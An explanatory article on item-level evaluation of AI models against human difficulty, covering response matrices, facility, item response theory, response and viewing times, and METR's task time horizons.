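# Comparing AI models with people item by item: human difficulty as an alternative to benchmark averages

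## What a benchmark average leaves out

A benchmark is a fixed set of test items (questions, images or puzzles) with known answers. Researchers use benchmarks to compare artificial intelligence (AI) models with one another and with people, usually by accuracy, the share of items answered correctly. Item-level comparison uses the same answers without averaging them first. Researchers match each right or wrong answer with how hard people found that item, to see whether the model fails where people fail. They measure this human difficulty from the answers, response times or judgements of a stated group of people, called the cohort.

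Designers of school and psychological tests have long examined their items one at a time, but AI researchers often lack the records to do so. *Rethink reporting of evaluation results in AI* (Burnell, Schellaert and colleagues, 2023) cited a count in which only 4% of papers at leading AI venues reported their evaluation results in full, and called on researchers to publish every system's score on every item. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) repeats the demand, arguing that evaluators routinely discard item-level records once they have the averages. Its accompanying archive, OpenEval, holds more than 10.7 million responses from 444 models.

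### The response matrix

Such records form a table called the response matrix, with one row per solver and one column per item. Each cell holds a 1 for a right answer or a 0 for a wrong one. The solvers can be models, people or both. *Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (Luo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses a matrix of 1,348 language models and 5,761 items from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning and language tasks. A leaderboard reduces those nearly 7.8 million entries to 1,348 percentages, one per model.

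Averaging across a row gives one solver's accuracy. Averaging down a column, using only the human rows, gives the item's facility, which is the share of the cohort that answered it correctly, so easier items have higher facility.

Take ten items whose facilities run from 0.95 down to 0.10, and two invented models.

| Item | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
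| Facility | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.595 |
| Model A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.70 |
| Model B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.70 |

Both models score 7 out of 10, while the average person scores 5.95. Model A fails the three items that people find hardest, as a fairly good student might. Model B solves item 10, which only one person in ten solves, but fails item 1, which 19 in 20 people solve. On average, 22% of people solve the items that A fails, compared with 90% for the items that B fails.

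These are two of the 120 possible rows with a total of 7 out of 10, since there are 10 × 9 × 8 / (3 × 2 × 1) = 120 ways to choose which three items to fail. A total of 5 fits 252 patterns, a total of 9 fits ten, and a total of 10 fits just one, so an average discards the most information about individual answers in the middle of the range and none at 0 or 10. *KCSAT-ML* (Park, Kim and Kim, 2026), a study of Korean university-entrance mathematics, illustrates the same contrast with two models that each score 7 out of 10.

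Two models can have nearly the same benchmark average but different strengths. Luo and colleagues give the example of OpenBuddy Llama-3-70B and Smaug Llama-3-70B, which are the same size and score 64.97% and 64.85% on BIG-Bench Hard, a difference of seven items out of 5,761. OpenBuddy is better at putting adjectives in the right order, while Smaug is better at logical deduction about three objects.

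Counting the items on which two rows match does not recover the pattern either. *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026), a study of visual grouping in models and people, calculates that two solvers who are each right 95% of the time and make independent errors still match on 90.5% of items. Raw matching mostly reflects accuracy, so a useful measure of agreement has to correct for it.

### The argument from lost information

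The case for keeping the items apart has two premises and a conclusion:

1. An average over equally weighted items depends only on how many answers are right. Exchanging a success on one item for a success on another leaves it unchanged.
2. Patterns with the same total can differ in ways that matter to people who use a model, or who want to find out why it fails.
3. Therefore the average cannot settle a question whose answer depends on which items the model got right.

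The dependence on the total is plain arithmetic. That the pattern matters is an empirical claim, and it needs evidence.

There is good evidence that item-level results can help diagnose why models succeed or fail. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* examines simple deduction puzzles. In one, wolves fear mice, Emily is a wolf, and the solver must work out what Emily fears. Grouping the items by which models solved them produced groups that followed the animal in the answer. All 240 items with the answer "sheep" fell into one group, and 326 of the 332 with the answer "wolf" fell into another. The models' success depended partly on a leaning towards particular animals, whatever their skill at deduction, and a total score could not have revealed this.

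Dreyfuss and Raux (2024) provide the fullest evidence about users in *Human Learning about AI*. They gave 414 school mathematics problems to people and to ChatGPT 3.5. The model got 82% right, compared with 67% for people, and its success on a problem was unrelated to how hard people found it. Participants who had to predict the model's answers still expected it to do worse on problems that people find hard, though they expected a drop about half as steep as for another person.

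In another experiment, Dreyfuss and Raux built two sets of problems. People solved 78% of the easy set and 23% of the hard set, while the AI solved 66% of each. On an even mix, people average about 50% and the AI 66%, so anyone who looks only at those averages will give the AI every problem. Giving people the easy problems and the AI the hard ones would raise the share solved to 72%. After 60 practice choices with feedback, 34% of participants who saw the AI presented as human-like still gave it both sets. ChatGPT 3.5 is long out of date, but splitting the work helps whenever people beat a model on one kind of item and lose to it on another.

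Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan report a related result in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (2024), which uses 19,000 examples of people generalising from a model's answers on one question to its likely answers on others. When mistakes have serious consequences, a more capable model can do worse than a less capable one on the items people choose to give it, because the items it gets right are not the ones people expect.

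Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, found evidence against the idea that users will notice a model like B and abandon it. They showed 577 people an AI tool that made errors on either simple or complex diagrams, then asked how much they would pay to use it. Bids fell from 27 cents after one error to 21 cents after five. The average bid didn't differ significantly between errors on simple diagrams (23 cents) and errors on complex ones (25 cents). But somebody whose work consists of items like 1, 2 and 3 still gets three right answers from A and none from B.

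### When the average is enough

If a benchmark's purpose is to rank models by how many items they get right, the average is enough, provided the mix of items is fixed and every item counts the same. Such rankings have also held up across datasets. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, an essay from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, describes how the order of models on ImageNet, the image-classification benchmark that dominated the 2010s, carried over to many other datasets, including one that researchers built to be as unlike ImageNet as possible. The accuracies did not carry over. The essay says this stability does not extend to the benchmarks now common for language models, which pool many different tasks. On these benchmarks, adding a few weak models to the comparison can change the order at the top.

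The average would also be enough if every solver who managed a hard item also managed all the easier ones. Psychometricians call this pattern a Guttman scale. The total score then shows which items a solver got right, so 7 out of 10 can only mean items 1 to 7. Model A fits this pattern, but model B does not, and real models also depart from it. *Geometric Parrots* (2026), a study of spatial and physical reasoning, reports results for ten models on five sample items. Only one model solved the hardest item, and only one other model solved the second hardest. Those two models ranked seventh and fourth overall, while better-known systems such as Claude Opus 5 missed both items.

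Changing the mix of items can break the tie between A and B even if neither model changes. If the benchmark had three more items like 1, 2 and 3, A would get 10 out of 13 right and B would still get 7. If the three extra items were like 8, 9 and 10 instead, the scores would be reversed.

Even on a fixed mix, an average involves a choice of weights. Burnell and colleagues point out that in BIG-bench, the larger collection from which BIG-Bench Hard comes, a task about sports counts for as much as one about cause and effect. In *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2025) drop the equal weights and use item response theory (IRT), a family of statistical models that estimate each solver's ability and each item's difficulty together from the response matrix. When they ranked more than 3,000 language models by estimated ability instead of accuracy, between 23% and 31% moved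 by more than ten places, and models with identical accuracy received different ability estimates. Whether the new ranking is better depends on whether the items that IRT weights more heavily should count for more.

### Methods that resemble item-level comparison with people

The most common remedy for an uninformative average is to break it down by category, which often works. Burnell and colleagues cite a face classifier with 90% accuracy that misclassified 34.5% of darker-skinned women and 0.8% of lighter-skinned men. *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) tests models that take scans and text as input. The most accurate, MedGemma, answered 69.8% of all items correctly. On atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung, it detected 94.7% of true cases but also wrongly flagged about 68% of the scans without the condition.

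A category score is still an average, so it leaves out the same information. Suppose that items 1, 4, 5, 6 and 8 in the table are algebra and the rest geometry. Models A and B then both score 4 out of 5 in algebra and 3 out of 5 in geometry, so the breakdown shows no difference between them. Luo and colleagues found a real case in a task about humorous misspellings of names, where two versions of the same model scored 109 and 113 out of 250. One version led by about 30 percentage points on items where the correct answer was option A, and the other led by about 35 points where it was option C. Human difficulty orders items both across categories and within each one.

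Other studies estimate difficulty from the models' own results, counting an item as hard if most models fail it. Li and colleagues do this for single items. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) does it for whole benchmarks, placing 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one scale without human data. This approach lets Li and colleagues cut a test's length by up to 90%, and lets Ho and colleagues track progress over years in which one benchmark after another became too easy. But it cannot show whether models fail on the same items as people. If most models in the pool were like B, item 1 would count as hard, and B's failure on it would look ordinary.

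Calibration research measures whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy. A well-calibrated model is right on 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence. If A and B both gave every answer in the table with 70% confidence, both would be perfectly calibrated, even though one fails on the items people find easiest and the other on the items people find hardest.

### People as an outside yardstick

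A 0 in the response matrix can come from a failure of perception or of reasoning. In this field, perception means extracting the facts a problem needs from the input, such as which shapes are present and where, and reasoning means drawing a conclusion from those facts. Suppose a question shows a triangle with two angles marked and asks for the third. A model gets a 0 if it misreads 40 degrees as 46, which is a perception failure, or if it reads both angles correctly but subtracts their sum from 360 instead of 180, which is a reasoning failure. Human difficulty can offer a hint, since a model that misses what nearly everyone sees at a glance may well have misread the picture, but right-or-wrong records alone are not enough to tell which failure occurred.

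Human difficulty is an appealing measure because it doesn't change with the set of models being compared. Park and colleagues stress that their error rates come from examinees who sat the exam before any model attempted it. Human difficulty also resembles users' own sense of what is hard, as the predictions in Dreyfuss and Raux's experiments showed.

Independence does not make human difficulty the correct measure of how hard an item is. An item's facility depends on the cohort, so item 9 might have a facility of 0.20 among school leavers and 0.95 among mathematicians. People also find some items hard for reasons that don't apply to a machine, such as the tedium of multiplying two long numbers. Anthis and colleagues give the example of the calculator, which everyone trusts even though its abilities are utterly unlike a person's. Low agreement with people therefore needs explaining, but it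 is sometimes welcome. Burnell and colleagues describe a breast-cancer screening system that outperformed six radiologists overall but missed several cancers that all six had caught. Pairing the system with a radiologist could catch cancers that the system alone would miss.

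## Difficulty measured by how many people answer correctly

The simplest estimate of human difficulty is facility, the share of the cohort that gets an item right. Facility is part of classical test theory, the older of the two main approaches to analysing tests, which treats each person's score as a true score plus random error. How well facility estimates difficulty depends on how many people answered and who they were.

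### How precise a facility is

When a sample of people stands in for a larger population, chance pushes the sample's facility above or below the population's. The standard error gives the typical size of this chance error:

standard error = √(p(1 − p) / n)

Here p is the facility and n is the number of people. For item 5 in the earlier table, p is 0.70, so p(1 − p) is 0.21.

| People | Standard error | Range that holds about 95% of samples |
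|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.102 | 0.50 to 0.90 |
| 100 | 0.046 | 0.61 to 0.79 |
| 100,000 | 0.0014 | 0.697 to 0.703 |

Twenty people are too few to rank items of similar difficulty reliably. Suppose 20 people answer item 5 and another 20 answer item 6, whose true facility is 0.60. The harder item will look easier about 20% of the time. With two groups of 100 this happens about 6% of the time, and with two groups of 100,000 practically never. Halving the standard error takes four times as many people.

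The formula is unreliable at the extremes. If all 20 people solve an item, the formula gives a standard error of zero, yet an item with a true facility of 0.86 still has about a 5% chance of being solved by everyone in a group that size. A small cohort therefore can't distinguish an item that everybody solves from one that one person in seven fails. This makes it harder to tell whether a model fails on items that people find trivial.

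### Discrimination

Two items can have the same facility even though different people solve them. Test designers check for this by ranking people by total score and comparing the top and bottom of the ranking. Suppose 100 people take a test, and 24 of the top 25 solve an item, against 10 of the bottom 25. The item's discrimination is the difference between the two groups' success rates, 0.96 − 0.40 = 0.56. If 18 people in each group solve it, the discrimination is zero, and success on the item has no visible connection with what the rest of the test measures. A negative value means that the bottom group does better on the item than the top group, which is often a sign of a wrong answer key or a trick question.

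Facility limits how large the gap can be. If 95 of the 100 people solve an item, only five fail it, and even if all five are in the bottom group, the gap is 0.20. Test designers who throw out items with low discrimination therefore tend to throw out the ones that nearly everyone solves. This makes sense for a test meant to rank people, but it removes the items on which an AI model's failure would be most surprising, which makes the test less useful for comparing models with people.

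### The Rasch model and its extensions

The other main approach is IRT, and its simplest form is the Rasch model, which the Danish statistician Georg Rasch published in 1960. It gives each person an ability, θ, and each item a difficulty, δ, on a single scale. The probability that the person solves the item is

P = exp(θ − δ) / (1 + exp(θ − δ))

A person whose ability (θ) equals an item's difficulty (δ) has a 50% chance of answering it correctly. If θ = 0 and δ = 1, then exp(θ − δ) is exp(−1), or 0.368, and the probability of a correct answer (P) is 0.368 / 1.368, or 27%. A person with θ = 2 has a 73% chance on the same item.

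Nobody observes θ or δ directly, so software estimates them by finding the values that make the response matrix most probable. It calculates the matrix's probability by multiplying together P for every 1 and 1 − P for every 0. Only the difference between θ and δ enters the formula, so adding the same amount to every ability and every difficulty leaves every P unchanged. Analysts therefore have to choose a zero point, and they usually use the cohort's average ability. An average member of that cohort then has a 27% chance of correctly answering an item with a difficulty of 1.

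The Rasch model assumes that all items separate strong from weak solvers equally sharply. The two-parameter model drops this assumption by multiplying θ − δ by a discrimination parameter, a, which sets how steeply the chance of success rises with ability. The slides for *Item Response Theory for NLP*, a conference tutorial by Lalor, Rodriguez and colleagues (2024), illustrate a negative value with the riddle "What's brown and sticky?", which has a discrimination of −0.3 in their example.

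A third parameter, c, sets a floor for guessing. On a question with four options, even someone who knows nothing should be right about a quarter of the time. The full formula is

P = c + (1 − c) / (1 + exp(−a(θ − δ)))

When a = 1 and c = 0, this reduces to the Rasch model. For the person with θ = 0 and the item with δ = 1, a floor of c = 0.25 raises the chance of a correct answer from 0.27 to 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.27 = 0.45. The table shows the same item under each version of the model.

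| Ability θ (item difficulty δ = 1) | Rasch | Steeper item (a = 2) | Rasch with a floor of 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.12 | 0.02 | 0.34 |
| 0 | 0.27 | 0.12 | 0.45 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.63 |
| 2 | 0.73 | 0.88 | 0.80 |

The floor c also changes the meaning of δ, which becomes the ability at which a person's chance of answering correctly is halfway between c and 1. When c = 0.25, that chance is about 63%. Researchers often describe δ as the ability at which the chance is 50%, but that is true only when c is zero.

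Guessing also distorts facility, the proportion of people who answer correctly. If 27% of people know the answer to a four-option question and the rest pick at random, the facility is 0.45. An open-answer version would have a facility of 0.27, so a raw comparison would make the multiple-choice version look much easier. Real guessing is rarely random, and people who don't know the answer can score below 25% when a wrong option is tempting.

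### When facility is enough

If everyone answers every item, the Rasch model puts the items in the same order as facility does, because an item's estimated difficulty depends only on how many people solved it. A person's estimated ability likewise depends only on how many items they solved, so models A and B from the earlier table, with 7 out of 10 each, would get the same ability. The two-parameter model can give them different abilities, but only if the items differ in discrimination, because it gives more weight to success on sharply discriminating items.

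IRT is necessary when people answer different items. Adaptive tests, including those that produced some of the data on children, give harder items to people who are doing well. Suppose item X has a difficulty of 1 and goes only to people with an ability of 2, while item Y has a difficulty of −1 and goes only to people with an ability of −2. X's facility is 0.73 and Y's is 0.27, so X looks far easier even though it is two units harder. Fitting a Rasch model can correct this, provided that some items or people link the two groups. Without such a link, the data can't distinguish a hard item given to able people from an easy item given to ordinary people.

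Fitting an IRT model requires each person's answers, but many organisations publish only the percentage who got each item right, as with the Korean exam statistics. Researchers can still put these percentages on a scale like that of the Rasch model by taking ln((1 − p) / p), where p is the proportion who answered correctly. A proportion of 0.27 becomes a difficulty of about 1. The conversion keeps the items in the same order but stretches the ends of the scale, so a drop from 0.95 to 0.90 becomes nearly four times as large as a drop from 0.55 to 0.50. It is an approximation because it treats everyone in the cohort as having the same ability.

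### The cohort behind the number

Both measures depend on who answered. The item with δ = 1 has a facility of 0.27 in a group whose members all have an ability of 0, and 0.73 in a group whose members all have an ability of 2. IRT is supposed to solve this problem by estimating ability separately. If the model holds, δ stays the same in both groups once the analyst has put them on a common scale.

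Relative difficulties measured in one group apply to another only if they stay the same from group to group, and age and schooling can easily change them. A question about the angles of a triangle may be harder than a long multiplication for pupils who haven't studied geometry, and easier for those who have. Lalor, Wu and Yu (2016), in *Building an Evaluation Scale using Item Response Theory*, had a similar problem with an item that asked whether a sentence about soccer players contradicted a sentence about football players. Most Americans would say yes, but people elsewhere might well treat the two words as synonyms. The researchers removed the item, whose right answer depended on where the solver came from.

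Measured difficulty also depends on how motivated people are. People who take a test that doesn't count, or who earn a fixed sum for finishing it, have a reason to hurry. Hurrying probably lowers accuracy more on long items than on short ones, so long items will look harder than they would if people were trying.

With self-selection, a very precise estimate can still be quite wrong. Suppose half of a school year enters a contest, and 60% of the entrants solve a certain item, while only 20% of the other pupils would have solved it. The true facility for the whole year is 0.40. With 100,000 entrants, the estimate from the contest is 0.60 with a standard error of 0.0015, and more entrants would not bring it any closer to 0.40.

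How much this matters depends on how the facilities are used. If the entrants are better at everything, every item's facility rises and the order of the items may hardly change, so a comparison based on order will still work. But a rule such as "items that 90% of people solve" will select different items. If the entrants are better at some topics than others, the order changes too.

### Early tests of neural networks against human difficulty

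Lalor and colleagues were among the first to use human-fitted IRT to evaluate language software. Their items were sentence pairs from the SNLI dataset. The solver decides whether, given the first sentence, the second must be true, might be true or must be false, a task called natural language inference. The researchers drew 90 pairs on which all five original annotators had agreed and 90 on which four of the five had. They paid about 1,000 crowd workers in the United States to answer each set, and after checking that the workers were paying attention, kept 976 for the first set and 983 for the second.

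The researchers also used the fitted model to weed out items whose curves were too flat or didn't rise steadily with ability, leaving 124 of the 180 pairs. From the set with one dissenting annotator, they dropped all 30 pairs whose second sentence had to be true if the first was, because no version of the model that they could interpret fitted the answers. They had to build a separate scale for each type of answer, since spotting contradictions turned out to be a different ability from spotting what must follow.

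They then placed an LSTM, a type of neural network that was standard for text at the time, on these scales. On the unanimous pairs whose second sentence had to be true, its accuracy was 96.5%, but its estimated ability was only at the 45th percentile of the crowd workers. On contradictions with one dissenting annotator, its accuracy was 78.9% and its estimated ability was at the 96th percentile. The LSTM ranked much lower among people on the first set, despite its higher accuracy, because that set was easy for everybody.

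The 45th percentile is unreliable, though. An average worker had better than an 80% chance of answering each item on that scale correctly, so a few mistakes are enough to move a solver from the top half to the bottom half. The researchers also used different sets of items for the two kinds of score. They estimated ability from the pairs kept for the scale, but measured accuracy on the much larger set of all SNLI test pairs with the same answer and level of annotator agreement.

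In a second study, *Understanding Deep Learning Performance through an Examination of Test Set Difficulty*, Lalor, Wu and colleagues (2017) tested whether items that are hard for people are also hard for networks. They reused the sentence pairs and added 134 sentences from film reviews, which 1,000 workers had rated as positive or negative. They trained three types of network on 100 to 500,000 examples for the sentence pairs and on up to 75,000 for the reviews. They then fitted a regression that used an item's difficulty for people and the amount of training to predict whether a network answered the item correctly.

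Items that were easier for people were also easier for all three networks, at every amount of training. With more training, the odds of success rose faster on easy items than on hard ones. These results were not guaranteed, because the networks played no part in setting the difficulties. The film reviews were an exception: two of the three networks got worse on the hardest reviews as their training data grew.

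Some of the hardest items in these studies have debatable answers. One review reads "Still, it gets the job done - a sleepy afternoon rental." The answer key labels it negative, and its difficulty is 1.78, compared with −2.46 for a review that calls a film the stupidest of the season. Many workers presumably took the first review as mild praise, and it is hard to say they were wrong. One of the harder sentence pairs has people watching a tournament in a stadium and people sitting outside on the grass. The key labels the pair a contradiction, but some stadiums have lawns for spectators. The low share of correct answers on such items reflects doubt about the right answer as well as the effort of finding it, and a network that gets worse on them may just be giving answers that differ from a questionable key. Lalor and colleagues also suggest that the hardest reviews may be more subjective than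 the rest.

These networks are now outdated. They learned a single task from labelled examples, and their results don't show where today's models fail. But the design, which estimates difficulty from people's answers before testing any models, is still sound.

### Difficulty fitted to models' own answers

IRT needs only a matrix of responses, and the respondents don't have to be people. *Item response theory in AI* (Martínez-Plumed, Prudencio and colleagues, 2019) treats classifiers as the test-takers and each case they had to classify as an item. *When AI Difficulty is Easy* (Martínez-Plumed, Castellano and colleagues, 2022) calls difficulty "anthropocentric" if it comes from a human population and "AI-centric" if it comes from AI systems.

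Estimating difficulty from models' answers instead of people's is attractive mostly because it saves human work. Lalor and colleagues needed about 2,000 workers for half an hour each, or about 1,000 hours in total, to cover 180 items. At that rate, MMLU-Pro, a test of 12,032 questions across many subjects, would take about 67,000 hours. Models' answers to these questions have already been recorded. Qu, Heng and colleagues (2026) fitted a two-parameter model to the answers of 2,211 language models on all 12,032 questions in *An Interpretable and Scalable Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models*.

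Such estimates are useful for ranking models and shortening tests, as Li and colleagues showed, and they can also reveal gaps in a benchmark. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty*, estimated difficulties for 25 benchmarks, using 12 models of very different sizes for most of them. Eight of the benchmarks had no items in a stretch covering at least a tenth of the difficulty range, so a model could improve on problems of that difficulty without its score changing. The estimates changed little when the researchers left out any one of the 12 models. The new difficulties had an average correlation of 0.99 with the old ones, and the lowest correlation was 0.91.

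This stability shows only that the remaining models agree with the full pool, not whether people would agree. In their tutorial, Lalor and colleagues warn of a circularity in the method, since each system's estimated ability depends on which other systems are in the pool, and that choice is often arbitrary. Testing whether models fail on the same items as people still requires a second set of difficulties, estimated from people's answers.

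Qu and colleagues made this kind of comparison using MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems that human annotators had sorted into five difficulty levels. They estimated how hard each problem was for models from the answers of 140 models. Overall, the median difficulty for models rose with the human level, but within subjects there were exceptions at level 1 in geometry and level 3 in intermediate algebra. Difficulty for models also varied more at the higher levels, so a high label is a weaker guide to how hard a particular problem will be for them.

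The result gives some support for using models as stand-ins for people, but less than it appears to, because medians can rise steadily across five levels even when many individual problems are far out of place. Annotators also assigned the levels, so they don't measure how many people would have solved each problem.

Results were less encouraging in *EIP* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026), where 20 people judged which question was harder in each of 70 pairs. Three versions of IRT, fitted to the answers of 30 models, agreed with the human consensus on only 50% to 53% of pairs, which is about chance. Counting how many models failed each question raised agreement to 63%. The researchers' own method, EIP, which gives a question more weight when strong models fail it, reached 90%.

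When every model answers every question, a Rasch model should rank the questions exactly as the simple count does, so IRT's 13-point shortfall must have another cause, such as the fitting software or the handling of ties. EIP's 90% agreement with people depends on including models of different sizes. When Zhang and colleagues ran EIP on models from a single size group, agreement fell to between 39% and 64%.

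## Difficulty measured by time, spread of answers and judgement

Estimating facility takes many people, and the estimate barely separates items that nearly everyone solves. Researchers have therefore tried measuring human difficulty by how long people take, how much their answers differ, or how hard someone judges the item to be.

Two items show how these measures can disagree with facility. The first is to add thirty two-digit numbers. The second is a riddle: a farmer has 17 sheep and all but nine run away, so how many are left? Suppose 90% of adults get the sum right after three minutes' work, while 60% solve the riddle, the other 40% say eight, and nearly everyone answers it within ten seconds. The riddle is harder by facility, but the sum is harder by time.

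### Response time

Response time, the interval between an item's appearance and a person's answer, can distinguish items with the same facility. If everyone solves both 3 + 4 and 17 + 38, both have a facility of 1, but the second takes longer.

*How hard can it be?* (2017) measures a photograph's difficulty by how long crowd workers take to say whether it contains an object of a given class. The study covers 11,540 images from PASCAL VOC 2012, a standard collection for testing object recognition. The researchers point out that clutter, the number of objects, and an object's size and position can affect this time. People may respond slowly to a picture of a plainly visible dog in a crowded street because they have to search for it, even if everyone finds it.

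An answer can also be quick and wrong. In *Predicting Reaction Time to Comprehend Scenes with Foveated Scene Understanding Maps* (2025), participants looked at 277 scenes and pressed the space bar as soon as they thought they understood each one. Anyone who quickly misunderstood a scene would have a short reaction time. In a second experiment, the researchers hid each scene after two or four eye movements and compared participants' descriptions with those that five research assistants had written without a time limit. This comparison measures what people understood, so it is closer to facility.

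Reading a long question and typing a long answer take time, however easy the problem is. People also work more slowly when they are trying to be accurate than when they are trying to be fast. Someone who gives up on a hard item after five seconds records the same time as someone who found it easy. Analysts can avoid this last problem by keeping only the times of correct answers, but then the riddle counts as very easy, because the 60% who solve it do so in seconds.

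### Viewing time

Mayo, Cummings and colleagues (2023), in *How hard are computer vision datasets?*, limited how long people could see an image but not how long they could take to answer. The researchers showed photographs of household objects to 2,647 crowd workers. Each photograph stayed on the screen for 17, 50, 100, 150 or 250 milliseconds, or for ten seconds. A patterned image then replaced it to interrupt further visual processing, and the worker chose the object's name from a list of 50. The researchers analysed 4,771 photographs. Seven people saw each one at each duration, and nobody saw the same photograph twice.

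An image's minimum viewing time is the shortest duration at which at least half of the viewers name the object. In effect, the researchers measured facility at six durations and noted when it reached one half. With seven viewers, reaching half takes four correct answers, so chance plays a large part. If 60% of people would recognise an image after 100 milliseconds, a group of seven would still give fewer than four correct answers 29% of the time, making the image look harder than it is.

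Equipment and attention also affect accuracy. When Mayo and colleagues repeated the experiment in a laboratory with 12 people and 200 of the images, accuracy at 17 milliseconds was half as high as online. They attribute this mainly to online participants' slow monitors, which can show an image for about twice the intended time. At ten seconds, laboratory accuracy was nearly 100%, about ten points higher than online, probably because people at home were more distracted.

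Viewing time separates images that have the same facility when people can look for as long as they like. A mug in plain view and a mug half hidden in shadow might both have a facility near 1, even though people need 17 milliseconds to recognise the first and 250 to recognise the second. A sharp photograph of an obscure tool can be easy to see, yet few people can name the tool however long they look. Mayo and colleagues used familiar objects, so their times mostly reflect perception. They also cropped each photograph around its object, which removed the clutter that slows visual search. The method doesn't work for the sum or the riddle, because nobody can solve either in a quarter of a second.

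When difficulty is measured by how long people need to recognise an image, easy images account for nearly 90% of models' scores on ImageNet and ObjectNet, a set of photographs that people took in their own homes. The two sets were about equally hard for people, although models are less accurate on ObjectNet. Models did much worse on images that people needed longer to recognise, and in most model families the larger models did hardly any better on those images than the smaller ones. The exception was CLIP, which learns from images paired with text.

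### The time an expert needs

For longer work, the best-known measure comes from METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests AI systems. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, introduced it with 170 tasks in software and AI research. The shortest take people a second or two, while one of the longer ones is to make a program for testing financial trades run 30 times faster. The method has four steps:

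1. Skilled people attempt each task against the clock. The task's length, t, is the geometric mean of the successful times, so attempts of one hour and four hours give √(1 × 4) = 2 hours.
2. Each AI model attempts each task several times, and the researchers record how often it succeeds.
3. For each model, software fits a logistic curve that predicts the probability of success from the logarithm of t:

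   P = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(ln h − ln t)))

The fit uses the values of h and β that make the model's successes and failures most probable. The researchers call h, the task length at which P is 50%, the model's 50% time horizon.

If h is two hours and β is 1, the model's predicted chance of success is 80% on a half-hour task, 50% on a two-hour task and 20% on an eight-hour task. A larger β makes success fall more sharply as tasks get longer.

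When β is 1, this is the Rasch model, with ln h as the solver's ability and ln t as the item's difficulty, except that Kwa and colleagues fix the difficulties in advance from human times. The horizon therefore describes how long the tasks take people. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* notes that AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks the agents complete.

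Expert time differs from facility because METR leaves out failed attempts. If one expert finishes a task in an hour and nine fail, the task gets the same length as one that all ten finish in an hour. In HCAST, the source of most of the longer tasks, people succeeded in 286 of 558 timed attempts. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that accounting for failed attempts raises models' horizons by 28% to 47%.

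METR excludes some long but routine work. It would count a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because the work splits easily into separate parts. The time a task takes also depends on what people already know. When Kwa and colleagues timed repairs to METR's own software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it.

### Time horizons from 2025 to 2026

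In March 2025 the best models had horizons of around 50 minutes, which had been doubling about every seven months. According to figures from The Information cited in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), by November 2026 GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the doubling time was about 3.6 months.

These figures accompanied a new version of the test, which adds much longer and more open-ended tasks (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). In one task, models had to design new tests of AI for METR's staff, who found none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A task's length in hours doesn't measure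 how much of this kind of judgement it needs.

An earlier revision shows how much the choice of items matters. In January 2026 METR expanded the set from 170 tasks to 228 and re-estimated the horizons of 14 models. GPT-5's horizon rose by 55%, from 138 to 214 minutes, while one GPT-4 version's fell by 57%, from 8.5 to 3.6 minutes. Most of the change came from the new mix of tasks and chance variation between runs. The estimated doubling time for models released since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131.

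The revision also raised the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31, but METR had measured human times for only five of them, and the other 26 lengths were estimates. This made the time horizons of the strongest models hard to measure. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. In May 2026 METR added a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with that set of tasks.

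### Why tasks of equal length can differ in difficulty

The logistic curve gives a model the same chance of success on every task of the same length, but METR's results for GPT-5 varied widely among tasks near its horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If each attempt had an independent 50% chance of success, GPT-5 would succeed six times out of six on only one task in 64. Something other than human time makes some of these tasks much harder for GPT-5 than others.

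*METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* proposes a two-parameter model in which two tasks that each take people an hour can differ in difficulty, by an amount estimated from the results. Each task has its own discrimination, and its difficulty is a linear function of the logarithm of human time plus a random term specific to that task.

Tasks that take people the same time can differ in difficulty, which affects what an 80% horizon means. Suppose a model has an 80% chance of success on a one-hour task of average difficulty. Suppose also that half of one-hour tasks are easier, with a 97% chance of success, and half are harder, with a 35% chance. On a one-hour task picked at random, the model's chance is then only 66%. The hard tasks lower the average more than the easy ones raise it, because no chance can exceed 100%. At 50%, the two effects cancel out.

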